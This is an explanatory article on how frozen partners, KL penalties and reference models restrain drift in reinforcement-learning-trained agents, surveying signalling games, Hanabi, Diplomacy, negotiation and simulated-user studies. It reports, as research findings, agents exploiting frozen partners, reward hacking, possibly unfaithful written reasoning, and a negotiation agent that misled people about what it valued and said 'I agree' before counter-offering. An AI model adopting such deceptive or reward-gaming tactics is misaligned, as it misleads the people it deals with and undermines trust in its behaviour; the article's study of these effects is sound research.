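# Frozen partners and reference models as anchors against drift in AI training

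## What does it mean to tie a learning policy to a frozen counterpart?

In AI training, an anchor is a fixed or slowly changing counterpart that a learning system is tied to. Developers use anchors because a system that learns by trial and reward can drift, meaning that it changes in ways its designers did not intend and its reward does not require. For example, two agents rewarded for striking a deal by text message have no reason to keep writing English if a private code works as well. A simulated driver rewarded only for arriving may develop habits that no human driver would expect. The anchor can be a partner whose parameters stay frozen, a copy of the model saved before this training began, or a collection of saved players.

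### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers, called parameters, that determine those probabilities. For a chess program, the situations are positions and the actions are moves. For a language model, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action, so the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The probability of a response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

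In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more probable. The policy has no correct answers to copy, so when two ways of behaving earn the same reward, the reward does not make the policy more likely to adopt the one that people can understand.

An imitation policy is trained only to predict recorded human behavior. Examples include a language model trained only to continue human text and a driving network trained only on logs of human trips. Such a policy learns human errors along with human conventions, and nothing in its training pushes it to perform better than the people in the records.

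*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of methods that combine neural networks with tree search, found that authors use the term in several senses, but reserved it for settings with more than one player. According to the review, self-play is attractive because it gives the learner an opponent of comparable skill that improves as the learner does. It matters for drift because both sides can change together. If one copy begins to signal in a new way, the other has the same parameters and can adapt at the same moment. Their exchange can earn reward even if no outsider understands it.

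### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the probabilities that the two assign in the same situation. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P to Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. This is an average, over outputs drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes them than Q does, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

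Suppose a reference model answers some question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and the learner has moved to 50% each. Then

KL(learner to reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

KL(reference to learner) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The results differ because each direction averages over a different policy's outputs. If the learner answers "yes" every time, KL(learner to reference) falls to ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while KL(reference to learner) becomes infinite, because the reference still answers "no" one time in ten and the learner gives that answer no probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this contrast using the usual names for the two directions. "Reverse KL", from learner to reference, discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, and "forward KL",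 from reference to learner, penalises the learner for giving too little probability to what the reference supports. A learner can thus drop a minority habit of the reference, such as a rare dialect or a cautious phrasing, with only a small increase in reverse KL.

Reverse KL is more convenient in reinforcement learning. Developers can't sum over every possible paragraph, so they estimate the divergence from samples, and *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that each direction needs samples from a different policy. Reverse KL needs the learner's own outputs, which training produces anyway. Lambert describes the procedure in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Developers sample a response from the learner, score its tokens under both models, and subtract the reference's log-probability from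 the learner's. In the example above, a sampled "no" gives +1.61 and a sampled "yes" gives −0.59. Individual values can be negative, but their expected value, here 0.51, cannot.

Lambert shows that the ordinary loss for training a policy to imitate human examples equals the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, up to a constant that training cannot change. This loss therefore heavily penalizes the policy for leaving out anything that people in the data did.

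*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the objective includes a reward, how many different good answers the policy keeps depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference's probabilities. Textbooks often say that reverse KL seeks a single mode (a peak of probability) and forward KL covers them all, but that rule does not reliably hold in this setting.

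### Where the anchor sits

A designer can place the anchor in the learner's environment, as a partner with fixed parameters with whom the learner negotiates, plays or drives. The objective then has no term for the learner's distance from a reference model. If the partner responds only to English, a message in a private code gets no useful response and lowers the learner's reward. However, the learner remains free to change any behavior that doesn't affect the partner's responses, and it can increase its reward by exploiting the partner's quirks.

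The anchor can also sit in the objective, as a KL penalty. Training then maximises

reward − β · KL(learner to reference),

where β sets the strength of the tie. The reference takes no part in the task; it only supplies probabilities for comparison. Every departure costs something here, including a departure that no partner would notice and one that raises the reward. The optimum of this objective is a reweighted copy of the reference, with more weight on responses that earn more. Lambert traces the method back to dialogue agents in 2017, before large language models.

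A stored population uses many counterparts as the environmental anchor. The trainer saves a set of policies and draws a partner from it for each episode, so a learner that suits only one of them scores badly with the rest. The members may come from separate training runs, from models of different people, or from earlier stages of the learner itself. In the last case, the method is also self-play in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and the population grows as the trainer adds frozen copies of the learner one by one.

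These placements can occur together. A negotiating agent might talk to a frozen partner, which constrains what works in conversation, and also be trained with a KL penalty that constrains its phrasing.

### Whose habits the anchor holds, and for how long

Freezing a counterpart makes its behavior stable, but not necessarily human. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model of people's preferences supplies the reward, the learner and reference typically both start from a model fine-tuned on high-quality demonstrations. A learner that stays near that reference therefore stays near something that people wrote. A frozen player from a self-play run is just as stable, but its conventions may be arbitrary, so a learner tied to it could become very consistent and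 still baffle a human teammate.

The limiting case is a reference that gives every output the same probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a KL term toward this uniform reference only encourages random exploration, whereas a term toward a pretrained model keeps the learner close to earlier behaviour. The formula is the same in both cases, so what it preserves depends on where the reference came from.

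Anchors also differ in whether they move. A reference may stay fixed for the whole run, be replaced occasionally by a recent copy of the learner (a reference reset), or follow the learner gradually. He and colleagues study a gradual version with two KL penalties, one toward the initial model and one toward the current policy. They prove that these act like a single penalty toward a blend of the two policies, in which each probability is a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a starting policy of 0.9/0.1 and a current policy of 0.5/0.5 blend to 0.75/0.25. The current policy is 0.14 nats from that blend and 0.51 nats from the original. Its behaviour is the same in both measurements, so interpreting a low KL value requires knowing which reference policy was used.

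### Why a limit on step size is not an anchor

Most reinforcement learning on neural networks already includes a restraint that resembles an anchor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy, labeled "old", collects a batch of experience. The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch and compares each action's new probability with its old one. If an action turned out better than expected, raising the ratio of new to old probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches a ceiling, typically 1.2. If the action turned out worse, lowering the ratio helps only until it reaches 0.8. The ratio can still move past these limits, but doing so brings no further gain. At the end of the round, the new policy becomes the "old" one for the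 next round's comparisons.

This clipping is meant to prevent destructive jumps, and it works well. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues recorded an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. They also tried a KL penalty in place of the clip, and its best setting reached 0.74. That penalty also used the symbol β, but it measured distance from the previous round's policy, so, like the clip, it did not tie the policy to its starting point.

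Small updates in the same direction can move a policy much further from its starting point than the sum of their KL divergences suggests. Suppose the policy that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 is trained in rounds, each multiplying the probability of "no" by 1.2, the largest increase that the clip rewards. Nine rounds, the last one slightly smaller, bring that probability to 0.5. Each round moves the policy at most about 0.011 nats from the one before, and the nine divergences sum to roughly 0.05 nats, but the final policy is 0.51 nats from the original, about ten times that sum. This happens because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small displacement, so adding up the divergences of many small steps understates the total change. For comparison, the first PPO update on one of the robotics tasks moved the policy about 0.02 nats.

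Theoretical work also supports this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when updates are small enough, the ratio stays so close to 1 that the clip never acts, and learning proceeds, to a first approximation, as it would without the clip. In *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026) studied two agents that extend linked networks, such as hydrogen stations and the plants that supply them. They proved that cumulative drift has a limit at every iteration under an idealised update with a KL term, but that no such limit exists for the clipped update over the iterations in which the clip is inactive. This does not show that PPO drifts in practice. Like the clip, their KL term compares the policy with the previous one, so the result concerns the stability of training more than whether the policy stays close to the original.

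RLHF systems commonly use both restraints, for different purposes. He and colleagues describe the KL penalty toward the initial model as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without serving the intended goal, and clipping toward the current policy as a defence against unstable updates. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using language models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty toward a reference model. Their remaining restraints limit the gap between the policy in training and the slightly older one that generated its data. Such a run can be tightly regularised, yet it may still end far from the model it started with.

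### What people want an anchor to preserve

"Staying close" can refer to at least four different hopes. One is that the system keeps using ordinary language that a person can read. Another is that it keeps to conventions shared with people, such as which side of the road to take or what a particular bid means in a card game. A system can easily do one without the other. An agent could write flawless English but use the word "blue" to mean "I accept", and a driving policy has conventions to follow although it never writes a word.

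Many language models write out steps before they answer, and people would also like those steps to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model then does. Legible text can still be unfaithful. A KL penalty on the text compares the model's word probabilities with the reference's, but it doesn't directly check whether the words correspond to the decision. If the reference's own explanations were unfaithful, a close copy's would probably be unfaithful too.

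The last is the retention of earlier abilities, which some direct evidence links to distance. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Distance is still an incomplete guide to what a model forgets. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions paired with only their final answers. Drift from the original rose steadily, while average performance on reasoning tests first fell and never substantially exceeded its starting level. When they updated only selected layers, several configurations improved performance on the target task and preserved reasoning and general abilities. These experiments used supervised training, in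 which the model learns to copy given answers, so the figures may not transfer to reinforcement learning. In either kind of training, though, many policies lie at the same KL divergence from a reference, and they may have lost different abilities.

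## What drifts when nothing is held fixed?

Two agents that learn together can adopt private conventions and still score perfectly with each other, because reward alone does not favor the conventions people use. The problem appears only when one of them works with a partner it did not train with.

### Many codes earn the same reward

In a simple signaling game, a sender sees one of n equally likely states and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state, and both score a point if the guess is right. Any code that gives each state its own signal gets a perfect score if the receiver decodes it the same way. There are n! such codes, or 6 for three states and 3,628,800 for ten. A code that people already use scores no higher than the others.

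When a sender with code σ is paired with a receiver that learned code τ in a different training run, the receiver is right in state s only if σ(s) = τ(s). If each run settles on a code at random, τ(s) is equally likely to be any of the n signals, so the receiver is right with probability 1/n. A receiver that ignored the signals and guessed would do just as well. With three states, the two codes agree on all three states in one case out of six, on exactly one state in three cases, and on none in two, which averages to one state in three. A person who uses the human code with such an agent has the same 1/n chance of success.

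Suppose instead that the agents start with the human code. With exactly n signals, they have some protection against drift, because if the sender alone swaps two signals, the pair fails in two states and the lower reward discourages the swap. A single spare signal removes that protection. The receiver's response to a signal the sender never uses doesn't affect the reward, so other updates can change it as a side effect. If the receiver comes to interpret the spare signal as state 1, the sender can switch to it without reducing the reward, and the old signal for state 1 becomes the spare. A pair can reach any other code through a series of such moves, with no loss of reward at any step. English has a huge number of spare signals, since most words and phrasings aren't used in any given task.

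Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained pairs on an even simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Over 30 runs, self-play pairs learned to collect the full point together but failed with partners from other runs. Two strangers who choose at random among the nine levers average 0.11 points, but they would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth. Self-play doesn't lead to that choice because a pair trained together can earn 1 point by settling on any of the other nine.

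*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses a signaling game with a known correct language. The sender describes an object with five properties, each with five possible values, using a vocabulary of 25 words, one for each value. After pretraining, the agents scored about 65% on both word choice and reconstructing the object. Further training on the reconstruction task alone raised both scores, but the task score ended higher, so the agents sometimes succeeded with wrong words. Agents that started from scratch did almost as well at the task with a language score close to zero.

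### Agents that start from human language

A 2017 negotiation experiment had already shown that agents trained on human dialogue could drift away from English. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this drift sentence by sentence in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, using a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The game then trained them without checking the English. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, and the second learned to predict that sentence from whatever the first sent.

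The German translation's BLEU score, a 0–100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English translation's fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated the last word several times. The second agent still produced good German about an older man in a black shirt. In one run, "punk" came to stand for "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had written "child", although no training data linked the two words.

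Most of this drift was unnecessary for improving the German. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German score rose to 22.37, about three quarters of the gain, and the English did not change. When they let both agents learn but also rewarded English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, the German score rose to about 27 or 28, higher than without that reward. The English became more fluent but still lost content, such as the color of the jacket. Adding a reward for messages that matched the picture being described recovered more of the meaning.

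Lu and colleagues repeated the translation game with a different training method, which passes the task's error signal back through the words instead of using trial and reward. The German score rose 11.32 points and the English score fell 10.2, so the drift did not depend on one algorithm. Freezing the first agent cut the German gain by more than half. They also tested a remedy, seeded iterated learning, and switched it off partway through several runs. The English score then dropped sharply while the task score kept rising, which suggests that a long period of good English does little to prevent drift once the remedy is removed.

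These experiments led researchers to distinguish several kinds of drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes structural drift (grammar), semantic drift (word meaning) and pragmatic drift (how a listener interprets a message in context). Lu and colleagues list "functional" drift instead of pragmatic drift. In functional drift, language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

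| What drifts | Example | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" | Probability of the message under a separate language model |
| Word meaning | "tree" refers to the ground | Probability of the message given the picture, word overlap with human captions, or whether a separate model can find the right picture from the message |
| Use in context | "Mike has a hat" picks out one of two pictures in which Mike has a hat | Success with the agent's own listener minus success with human listeners |

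The data for the last row come from a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must pick the right one. A speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues trained from scratch succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had learned with, but with people it succeeded 50% of the time, which is chance. A speaker trained only to imitate human captions succeeded with people 78% of the time. After it was then trained on reward alongside a listener that was also learning, its success with that listener rose from 77% to 82%, but its success with people fell to 62%.

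They then ruled out bad English by having the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When only the choice of caption was learned, people understood the speaker slightly better than its own listener did, 92% against 88%. When both agents' image-processing networks could learn too, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%, though every message was still fluent and true. In the "Mike has a hat" example, which comes from this experiment, people had to guess while the listener chose correctly, perhaps because the two agents had come to associate the sentence with some other feature of the picture. A check on the text alone, such as its probability under a language model, cannot detect this kind of drift.

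### Conventions that fail with outsiders

Agents can develop private conventions without words. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about color or rank. The team tries to play cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each hint can carry only a little information, so good teams give hints extra meanings. The five colors are interchangeable under the rules, so any convention that depends on color has up to 5! = 120 equally good versions.

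Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

The size of this failure depends on the training method. When the agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, the cross-play score rose to 17.65. The researchers' own method, other-play, shuffles the colors separately for each player during training, so conventions tied to a particular color stop working. Together, the two changes raised the cross-play score to 22.07, with almost no loss in the self-play score.

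Success in cross-play doesn't guarantee success with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but averaged 9.15 with the club members. The other-play agent averaged 15.75, though its teams still lost all their lives in 45% of games. Other-play also did worse with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that its agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, an imitation of human players.

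The board game Diplomacy shows when this matters and when it doesn't. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player variant, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck.

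In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, so the players need no shared conventions. DORA only approximated such a strategy. An agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of DORA won about 90% of the time. DORA's human opponents could play unlimited practice games but did not find comparable weaknesses.

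The guarantee disappears with seven players, who have to form temporary alliances. One player's order to support an attack works only if it matches the attacker's order exactly, so two sensible plans can fail if they don't match. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, where equal skill would give 14.3%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two separately trained DORAs also did badly together, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone among six copies of the other. This fits the idea that each run had settled on its own way of cooperating. The seven-player opponents were bots, so the experiment did not directly test DORA with people.

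Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues concluded in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that in games involving cooperation, self-play would not be reliable with people even with unlimited computing power. They added that an agent trained from scratch with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

### Does strong pretraining make drift rarer?

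It probably does when the model already has the skills the task requires, but the direct evidence is limited. The 2019 translation agents had one layer of 256 units, while current language models start with a much better command of English.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to negotiation, using OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. For up to ten rounds, two copies of the model bargained over books, hats and balls, and the researchers then trained it on the dialogues that scored above average. In a version where each player kept its own points, the average score with human partners rose from 0.8 to 4.9. In a fully cooperative version it rose from 4.6 to 11.6, then began to decline before the tenth round. The model remained intelligible. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often, and the researchers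 found little sign of better bargaining.

The model still showed signs of specialization. In the version of the game where each player kept its own points, trained copies of the model reached agreement with each other in 96% of games and with people in 77%, a gap that Liao and colleagues attribute partly to human mistakes. The model's vocabulary also shrank in that version, though not in the cooperative one. In a third version, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but routinely failed to reach them with people. The researchers suggest that better language models may resist drift, but note that ten rounds of training may have been too few for it to develop. Training on selected dialogues may also cause less drift than reinforcement learning.

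A narrow vocabulary is weak evidence of drift, because *CORE* (2025) found that language models generally use less varied language when talking to copies of themselves than to other models, even without further training. Results from newer training methods also don't always show how far a model would drift without an anchor. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), for example, one model learns both to write tasks and to solve them, but the training includes a KL term that restrains it.

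The most direct recent comparison involves a model solving math problems without a partner. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The paper proves that such a reward places no upper limit on how far the written steps can drift from human language. To measure drift, the researchers gave other models part of a solution without the question and asked them to guess the answer the trained model would give.

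Llama's and Gemma's solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. Copies of the same model trained in separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following each other's solutions, which is a written counterpart of poor cross-play. Qwen's solutions were about as easy to follow after either kind of training, and its separately trained copies were better at following each other's solutions after reinforcement learning.

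Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to what each model could already do. Before training, Qwen answered about 61% of the problems correctly but often went on to invent further questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at about 8% and 3% and had to learn something new. If they are right, a strong model could still drift when its training moves on to tasks it cannot yet do. The experiment covers only three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting skill. The readers were also small language models, and people may find different text difficult.

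## What does a frozen partner preserve, and how does the learner exploit it?

A learner and a frozen partner can't invent a code together, because only the learner can change. But the learner can still exploit the partner's mistakes, and it can do so repeatedly because the partner never learns to correct them. In experiments, learners trained this way kept to ordinary English but often developed tactics that worked much better on the partner than on people.

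### A best response to one partner

Let J(π, ρ) be the average reward when a learner with policy π interacts with a partner with policy ρ. Self-play training changes both policies. With ρ frozen, training searches for the π that maximizes J(π, ρ), which game theorists call a best response to ρ. The partner's probability of giving each reply to each message stays the same throughout training, so the partner becomes part of the environment and the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

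In the signaling game with n states, for example, a sender paired with a frozen receiver that knows the human code earns the full reward only by using that code, whereas in self-play any of the n! codes can earn it. Freezing the receiver also stops gradual drift through spare signals, because that drift requires the receiver to change. But if the frozen receiver already interprets a spare signal as state 1, the sender can use that signal even if no person would understand it. A frozen partner therefore preserves its own understanding, which matches human understanding only as far as the partner was a good copy of people.

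The learner also exploits the frozen partner's mistakes. Suppose the partner accepts a demand for 9 of 10 points 80% of the time and a demand for 6 points 95% of the time. The learner averages 7.2 points from the first demand and 5.7 from the second, so its best response is to demand 9. If people accept these demands 30% and 90% of the time, the learner will average 2.7 points with them by demanding 9, half the 5.4 it would average by demanding 6.

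An imitation policy can predict people well on average and still make errors like this. It learns from situations that people create, and if few people open by demanding nearly everything, the data contain few examples of how others react. Reinforcement learning tries many tactics and keeps the ones that score best. If two tactics would work equally well on people, it favors the one that the partner overrewards more.

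### The 2017 negotiation experiment

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers, covering 2,236 scenarios. In each negotiation, two people exchanged text messages to divide a set of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each person privately valued the items, with the full set worth 10 points. Both scored zero if they recorded different deals or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns. About 80% of the negotiations ended in a deal.

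The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict these dialogues. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then made two copies of the network and trained one by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations with the other. They kept the second copy fixed because, when they updated both, the agents' messages diverged from human language.

After every four reinforcement updates, the learner also received one supervised update on the human dialogues. The learner therefore had two anchors. The frozen partner limited which messages worked, and the supervised updates pulled the learner's wording back toward human wording. No agent in the comparison had only one of these anchors, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

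Before each turn, some agents also planned ahead by generating ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the highest average reward. The agent's own model generated both sides of these conversations, so planning also relied on a model's predictions of how people respond.

| Agent | Score with frozen partner | Deals with frozen partner | Score with people | Deals with people |
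|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning only | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Each score gives the agent's average first, and failed negotiations count as zero. Reinforcement learning raised both the agent's score and its share of completed deals with the frozen partner, but lowered both with people. When people did accept a deal, the agent with planning added averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent. If people had reached deals with it as often as they did with the imitation agent, it would have averaged about 6.1 points overall instead of 4.6.

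Lewis and colleagues say that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitation agents in negotiations with people. That is true of completed deals, and the agent with both methods also outscored its human partners. But when failed negotiations are included, neither reinforcement-learning agent matched the imitation agent's 4.7 points.

Agents that pursued reward, whether through training or planning, tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This helps explain the gap, because repetition worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often chose to leave with nothing rather than give in.

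The agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning also tended to begin messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this habit because, in the human data, a message beginning with "I agree" usually comes near the end of a dialogue and the other person rarely continues bargaining. A partner trained to imitate those dialogues would tend to accept whatever follows the phrase. This is pragmatic drift, because the words are still ordinary English but the agent no longer uses "I agree" to mean what people mean by it.

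Other tactics did work on people. In one game, the agent asked for everything except the ball, including four books that were worth nothing to it. It then gave up the books as a concession and got the hats, for the full 10 points. The frozen partner had kept the agent understandable but hadn't stopped it from misleading people about what it valued.

By the paper's main measure, perplexity, the agent's language changed little after reinforcement learning. Perplexity is the agent's uncertainty about the next word in human messages, expressed as a number of equally likely choices. On held-out dialogues it rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The forward KL divergence from human messages to the agent therefore increased by about 0.07 nats per token, the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities. Perplexity measures how well the agent predicts what people write, so it can't be used to detect that people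 dislike the agent's own messages.

### Partners that refuse

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced the failed negotiations to how readily the frozen partner agreed. The partner was trained to imitate human dialogues, most of which ended in a deal, so it had few examples of refusal to learn from. In one conversation it accepted a deal that gave the learner 8 points and itself none. When two copies of the trained learner negotiated with each other, both kept repeating their demands.

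The researchers then used that stubborn learner as the next frozen partner. During training, both sides scored zero if a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, so a new agent that refused to compromise would often earn nothing. About 100 people negotiated with each version. They failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of conversations with the agent trained against the original partner and in 9.7% with the agent trained against the stubborn one. People's average score rose from 4.70 to 6.18. The agent's score rose from 5.58 to 5.90, but the study found no significant differences between the agents' scores.

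Changing the reward also helped. Some agents received their own score minus three quarters of the difference between the two players' scores, which made lopsided deals less attractive. Only 5% to 6% of their conversations with people failed, whichever partner they had trained with. So a partner that accepts bad deals is much less of a problem when the reward gives the learner little reason to propose them. Chawla and colleagues also tried training against a variety of partners, but training became unstable when the partner wasn't fixed.

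Freezing the partner may be unnecessary with a stronger starting model, at least in a short run. Liao and colleagues froze neither side when they trained GPT-3.5 on the same game, and the model remained intelligible. It mainly learned to complete negotiations, which the 2017 agents could already do before they learned to push harder. In games with people that ended in a deal, its scores did not rise over the rounds of training (correlation −0.04). The share of messages with false or contradictory statements fell, from 27% to 6% in the version where each player kept its own points.

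Two 2026 studies returned to fixed opponents with much larger models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, using the same original model as the seller. The buyer had a private budget B, and the seller had a private cost C. When B was higher than C, a sale at price P gave the buyer a reward of

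(B − P) / (B − C),

which is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. Failing to reach a deal also gave 0.

Language models sometimes fail to follow their instructions, so a seller might agree to a price below its own cost. The researchers anticipated this, and their software intercepted such replies so the buyer couldn't profit from them. The check didn't prevent the seller from conceding too easily at prices above its cost.

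Unlike the 2017 partner, this seller often walked away. The buyer first learned to make very low opening offers, and many negotiations failed between the 12th and 20th rounds of training. It then raised its offers somewhat, and more negotiations ended in deals. Later it lowered its offers again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller talking, and about 90% of possible deals went through.

The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 with the seller it had trained against, 0.41 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the seller, and 0.12 with a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer. The untrained model earned 0.01, −0.27 and −0.37 with the same sellers. The drop from 0.77 to 0.41 is weak evidence of exploitation, since GPT-5.4 also lost about half its reward as a buyer when it faced the stronger seller (0.40 to 0.18), and it had not had this training. But the trained buyer completed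 only 75% of deals with the GPT-5.4 seller, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. This resembles the 2017 experiment, in which better prices came with fewer deals. Liu and colleagues did not test the buyer with people, who may react differently to tactics such as opening at $10 for a $70 product.

Training against a fixed opponent can make a learner less demanding. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two smaller models to imitate negotiations generated by self-play. This roughly doubled the models' share of the available gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model then restored the number of deals, but the models' share fell partway back. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish walking away for a good reason from accepting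 a bad deal. They recommend penalizing bad deals and training against more varied opponents.

### Simulated users

Chat assistants can also train with a frozen partner, in this case a language model that plays the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of partner matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the two language models that graded each conversation. (A frozen judge can be exploited too, but that is a separate problem.)

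One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The instructed model tended to be cooperative and write clear, well-structured requests, while the fine-tuned one was more often ambiguous or left out information.

| Assistant | Grade with role-playing user | Grade with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
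|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The grades run from 0 to 100. The last column comes from a study in which 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement and compared two assistants' replies at each turn. Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's grade by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the fine-tuned user. However, people showed no clear preference for this assistant over the untrained one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained assistant and to the one trained with the role-playing user (57.3%).

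More detailed instructions for the role-playing user narrowed the gap on a benchmark built from real requests. There, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and giving the simulated user a personality, such as impatience, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the win rate, while using a larger fine-tuned one raised it to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger model fine-tuned on human data imitates people more closely.

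The fine-tuned user's advantage was largest in creative writing, with no significant difference in math or coding. Whether an arithmetic answer is correct doesn't depend on who asked, so this pattern makes sense if a frozen partner matters mostly where success depends on how a person reacts.

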